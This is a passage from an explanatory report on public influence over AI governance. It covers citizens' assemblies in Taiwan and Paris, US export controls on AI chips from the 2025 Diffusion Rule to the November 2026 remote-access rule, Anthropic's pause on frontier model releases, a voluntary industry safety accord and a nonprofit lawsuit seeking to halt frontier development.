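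Organizers can also steer the result by choosing the subject, the experts and the questions. Taiwan's ministry asked participants whether its own new center for evaluating AI should adopt more criteria, and 88% said yes. The usual safeguards are outside experts and a booklet with both sides of each argument, and Taiwan had both. The fall in support for disclosing algorithms suggests that participants did not simply approve whatever they were shown. Using a language model to combine proposals gives organizers another way to steer the result, since a summary can drop an awkward idea. Tang says participants voted on the summary, which is a partial check because they can reject a bad summary but may not notice what it leaves out.

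The most serious objection is that ministers can ignore the recommendations. Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues respond to it in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* by citing the permanent citizens' assembly in Paris, which worked on homelessness rather than AI. Its members met politicians and civil servants three times to turn 43 ideas into a bill with 20 measures, which the city council adopted in July 2024. Opposition parties could attend the assembly's full sessions, and the council's rules had given the assembly a formal role since 2021. The city promised to review progress after a year.

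Claudia Chwalisz, who wrote that account, runs an organization that promotes assemblies. The mayor of Paris also wanted this one to succeed, and a hostile mayor could have produced a different result under the same rules. It also makes sense to leave the final decision with elected politicians, because voters can remove a council but not an assembly. In Paris, the bill became law only when the council voted for it. A government could reasonably promise to answer every recommendation by a fixed date without promising to accept any of them.

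### A citizens' track for global AI governance

Some organizers want to give assemblies a formal place in international talks on AI. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* presents a 2026 proposal to connect local and national assemblies with international meetings, including the AI summit planned for Geneva in 2027. The proposal was prepared for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due in July 2026.

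Davies and colleagues argue that without public involvement, AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. They draw on climate negotiations and a collection of participatory AI projects from every continent. Their main idea is to create "docking points", places on an official agenda where leaders would hear and discuss the results of public deliberations from around the world. Funders would pay for community assemblies and for the staff and institutions needed to connect them with global meetings. Assembly organizers would share teaching materials and methods.

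The proposal would help assemblies like the People's Panel, whose members had no official audience. But a docking point would require leaders only to listen, and neither the Global Dialogue nor the summits can pass laws. National governments can, but they would still decide whether to act on what they heard. Organizers would also have to choose which assemblies got a hearing, and those from countries that can afford to run them would have an advantage unless funders paid for assemblies elsewhere.

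Fraudulent advertising is one reason people might still want an international channel. Meta's staff concluded that verifying advertisers in only some countries would mostly move scams to others. An assembly in Taipei can ask Taiwan's legislature to protect people in Taiwan, but people elsewhere who now see the redirected advertisements have to persuade their own governments or Meta.

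## Access to advanced chips and the strongest models: decisions with little public say

Taiwan could make Meta verify its advertisers because Meta wanted to keep selling ads there. A government has much less power over a product that another country won't let it buy. The United States decides which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips, and a few American companies decide who may use the strongest models. These decisions affect billions of people, but very few of those people can take part in them.

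### How US rules reach chips made abroad

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of its AI chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of chips that sellers may not export to certain places without a license. Its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a sale from Taiwan to Malaysia can require a US license.

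The US Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI chips in October 2022, when it required licenses for sales to China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

### The three groups of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the license requirement to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. The middle group had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

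| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Taiwan | No license for companies based there if they certified that they would follow the rules |
| Most other countries | India, Brazil, Poland, Switzerland | A national cap, with larger amounts for approved companies |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | BIS would normally refuse a license |

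BIS set the cap in total processing performance, a score for how much arithmetic a chip can do. Each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined score of 790 million by the end of 2027. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, scores about 15,800, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. BIS could raise the cap by up to 100% for a government that promised to keep the chips secure.

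The cap was the same for large and small countries, so it allowed roughly one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 27 in Estonia. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies, so a German company could buy freely, while a Polish one had to share its country's cap or apply for special approval.

A company with that approval could have about 40,000 H100s in one country at first and 320,000 by 2027. BIS chose these amounts to stay about 12 months behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. American cloud companies could get approval to build in most of the world, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

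The rule therefore limited who could build the strongest models much more than who could use them. It put no new restrictions on using American models over the internet. A student in India could still pay for an American chatbot, but an Indian company would have found it hard to train a rival, so most of the profit from such chatbots would have gone to shareholders outside India.

### Comments on a rule already in force

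Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export controls from notice and comment and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on challenging an agency in court. BIS cites this section in the Diffusion Rule to explain why it skipped "notice of proposed rulemaking, opportunity for public participation and delay in effective date". People can still sue on other grounds, such as the Constitution, but they generally can't argue, as Santa Clara County successfully did against the FCC, that the agency failed to deal with their comments.

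BIS often asks for comments anyway, through interim final rules. These rules are legally binding once they take effect, but the agency may revise them later in response to the comments.

| Rule | Type | When people could comment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, first limits on AI chips for China | Interim final | After publication |
| October 2023, limits on more countries | Interim final | After publication |
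| January 2025, Diffusion Rule | Interim final | Until May 15, 2025, the day companies had to start complying |
| January 2026, easier sales of some chips to China | Final | No comment period |
| November 2026, overseas data centers | Interim final | Until January 19, 2027, two months after it took effect |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell certain chips to China and began judging applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Americans who thought these sales were dangerous had no formal opportunity to object.

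The Diffusion Rule was more open, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) delayed compliance for 120 days partly so that people could comment first. BIS (2025) had received 67 comments when the period closed, compared with 22 million on the repeal of net neutrality. The 67 comments aren't broken down into those from companies and those from others, but a 41-page document full of chip classification codes was unlikely to attract many ordinary people.

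The comments probably did not end the rule. On May 13, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. BIS could not have weighed comments that had yet to arrive. According to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), many American technology companies had warned against the rule before BIS published it. Governments friendly to the United States also protested, and President Trump had little reason to defend a Biden policy. Any of these pressures could explain the reversal.

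### The rule on overseas data centers

BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule for another 18 months, and in the meantime companies were unsure which requirements still applied. Chinese AI companies with operations in places like Malaysia may have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries without the necessary licenses, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed.

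Chinese companies could also use chips without importing them, by renting computing power over the internet from data centers outside China. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires sellers to get a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, and BIS adds together data centers that work as a linked network. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Comments close four weeks earlier, leaving BIS little time to change the rule before those operators must comply. The law firm advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS combines linked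 sites.

The rule also requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported this as a new requirement for all five countries. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the seller must report the sale. A Brazilian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a license when a qualifying American competitor in the same city does not.

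It is unclear which officials a citizen should have tried to persuade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is collecting comments on the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security advisers, wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

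News coverage and Congress probably had more to do with the timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster points to worldwide attention to chips reaching China and to predictions of tough questions from Congress. The House had already voted 369 to 22 for a bill on renting chips remotely, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data center contractor Introl. Given that margin, a more restrictive rule would probably have come eventually, even if no one had written to BIS.

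### Companies decide who uses the strongest models

Companies usually decide who may use their models and at what price, as Anthropic did when it offered Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 only to verified organizations. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

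The pause does not stop Anthropic from using new models itself, though as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each one for research on making AI more capable. Its researchers could then be working with a stronger model than any customer can buy.

There is a good case for Anthropic's pause because it protects people whom criminals might have attacked with the model's help, though scientists who could have used the model lose something. Anthropic weighed those interests by itself and can end the pause the same way. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can block a release, but the public does not choose the committee's members either.

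The federal government has mostly left these decisions to the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

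Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments made public so far concern safety checks and leave the companies free to decide who gets a model and what it costs.

Public opinion may have had some influence on the accord. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed at the White House that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But a voluntary promise is also an easy way for companies to put off a law. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did so through an ordinary regulation, the public could comment, which it could not do on the accord.

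### A lawsuit and a defense bill

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity.

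The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The main one lets a court order a company to stop unlawful or unfair conduct, but a private plaintiff must first show that it lost money or property. This requirement is hard for a campaign group to meet, although the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that money an organization spends to counter a harmful practice can count as such a loss.

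Using the companies' warnings against them is clever, but the nonprofits are asking one judge to settle a question that Congress has avoided, with consequences for users worldwide. The companies will presumably reply that the decision belongs to legislators. An order would also bind only the five defendants, so other developers, including Chinese ones, could continue.

Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the case a landmark, but in early December the lawsuit was less than a month old and no court had ruled on its merits. Anthropic's pause came 18 days after the filing and resembles a small part of what the nonprofits want. This is weak evidence that the lawsuit influenced Anthropic, because Amodei had supported slowing AI development before the nonprofits sued.

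Americans who care about chip exports can also write to Congress, which can change BIS's powers and the rules themselves. In early December, the Washington Sun reported that members were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defense bill, and its headline said they were seeking Trump's approval. Judging by the House vote on renting chips, the parties do not seem divided on chip exports, and constituents' messages probably help most on issues that don't divide the parties. But chip companies have a lot of money at stake and can pay lobbyists, and nobody has measured how much constituents' messages have contributed.

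### The people who can't vote for anyone who decides

The roughly 6.5 billion people who live outside the United States and China can't vote for the American president or Congress, and few own shares in the companies. Anyone in the world may comment on a US rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no legal duty to answer, and the June suspension of Anthropic's models had no published order to comment on.

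Their own governments are the more promising route, and some have won better terms. The United Arab Emirates was in the capped group under the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it agreed on an AI cooperation framework with Washington, and since July 10, 2026 its government and approved companies have been able to get advanced chips without a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Because hereditary rulers govern the Emirates, its case shows that a government can win better terms but is little evidence of its citizens' influence.

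China got quicker results by moving to restrict exports the United States needed. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. China then announced new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics factories need. After the two presidents met, each side agreed to suspend its measures, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The American rule was in force for six weeks, which is shorter than the comment period for BIS's November 2026 rule.

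The best example involving democracies is the allied protest against the Diffusion Rule. European voters could press their own ministers to complain, and the rule was later dropped. But American companies also wanted it dropped, and so, apparently, did the new administration. Nobody has shown that the allies' complaints were necessary or that voters prompted them.

Separate deals also favor countries with money, energy or minerals to offer. Under the Diffusion Rule, poor and rich countries in the capped group had the same published cap, and their governments could ask for more on published terms. After the rule was withdrawn, a government with little to trade had no guaranteed amount. Capped countries may have had good reason to dislike the rule, but some could do worse without it.

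People in countries without the chips can still use models over the internet if the developer and both governments allow it. They can also download open-weight models, which the Diffusion Rule did not restrict and which nobody can switch off from abroad. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so they protect people against losing access altogether but do not give them equal access.

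### The case for deciding without the public

BIS has serious reasons for not consulting people first. If it announced that sales to a country would need a license in six months, buyers there could stockpile chips before the deadline. Some of its evidence comes from intelligence agencies, which can't publish their sources. The technology also changes quickly, and some mistakes are permanent. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS gave the example of a terrorist group obtaining an advanced model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and keeping the model's abilities forever.

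There is also a democratic argument for exempting export controls from public comment. Voters elected the Congress that created the exemption, and a later Congress can end it. Voters also elect the president, who directs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

But BIS has not always acted as if speed were essential. It gave companies 120 days to comply with the Diffusion Rule, and then took 18 months to formally repeal it. A faster and more open repeal might have removed the confusion that Chinese companies may have exploited.

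Companies with lawyers in Washington knew that both the Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule were coming, and some lobbied against the Diffusion Rule before it appeared, while people without such lawyers were more likely to find out afterwards. National Law Review called the Diffusion Rule "long-anticipated", and the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, called the November 2026 rule "long-awaited".

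Not every question in these rules depends on secret evidence. Judging whether a chip would help the Chinese army may require intelligence, but intelligence is much less useful for deciding whether India and Estonia should have the same cap, or whether American companies in Brazil should be exempt from a requirement that applies to Brazilian ones. Those questions are about how to share chips, and the people affected know things about them that BIS may not.

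Congress could let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keep issuing export rules that take effect immediately, but have each rule lapse unless BIS answers significant comments on it within a year. Buyers would have no chance to stockpile because the rule would already be in force, and BIS could explain its choices without revealing its intelligence. BIS would also have to answer significant comments from abroad, so a Brazilian cloud company, for example, would at least get a response.
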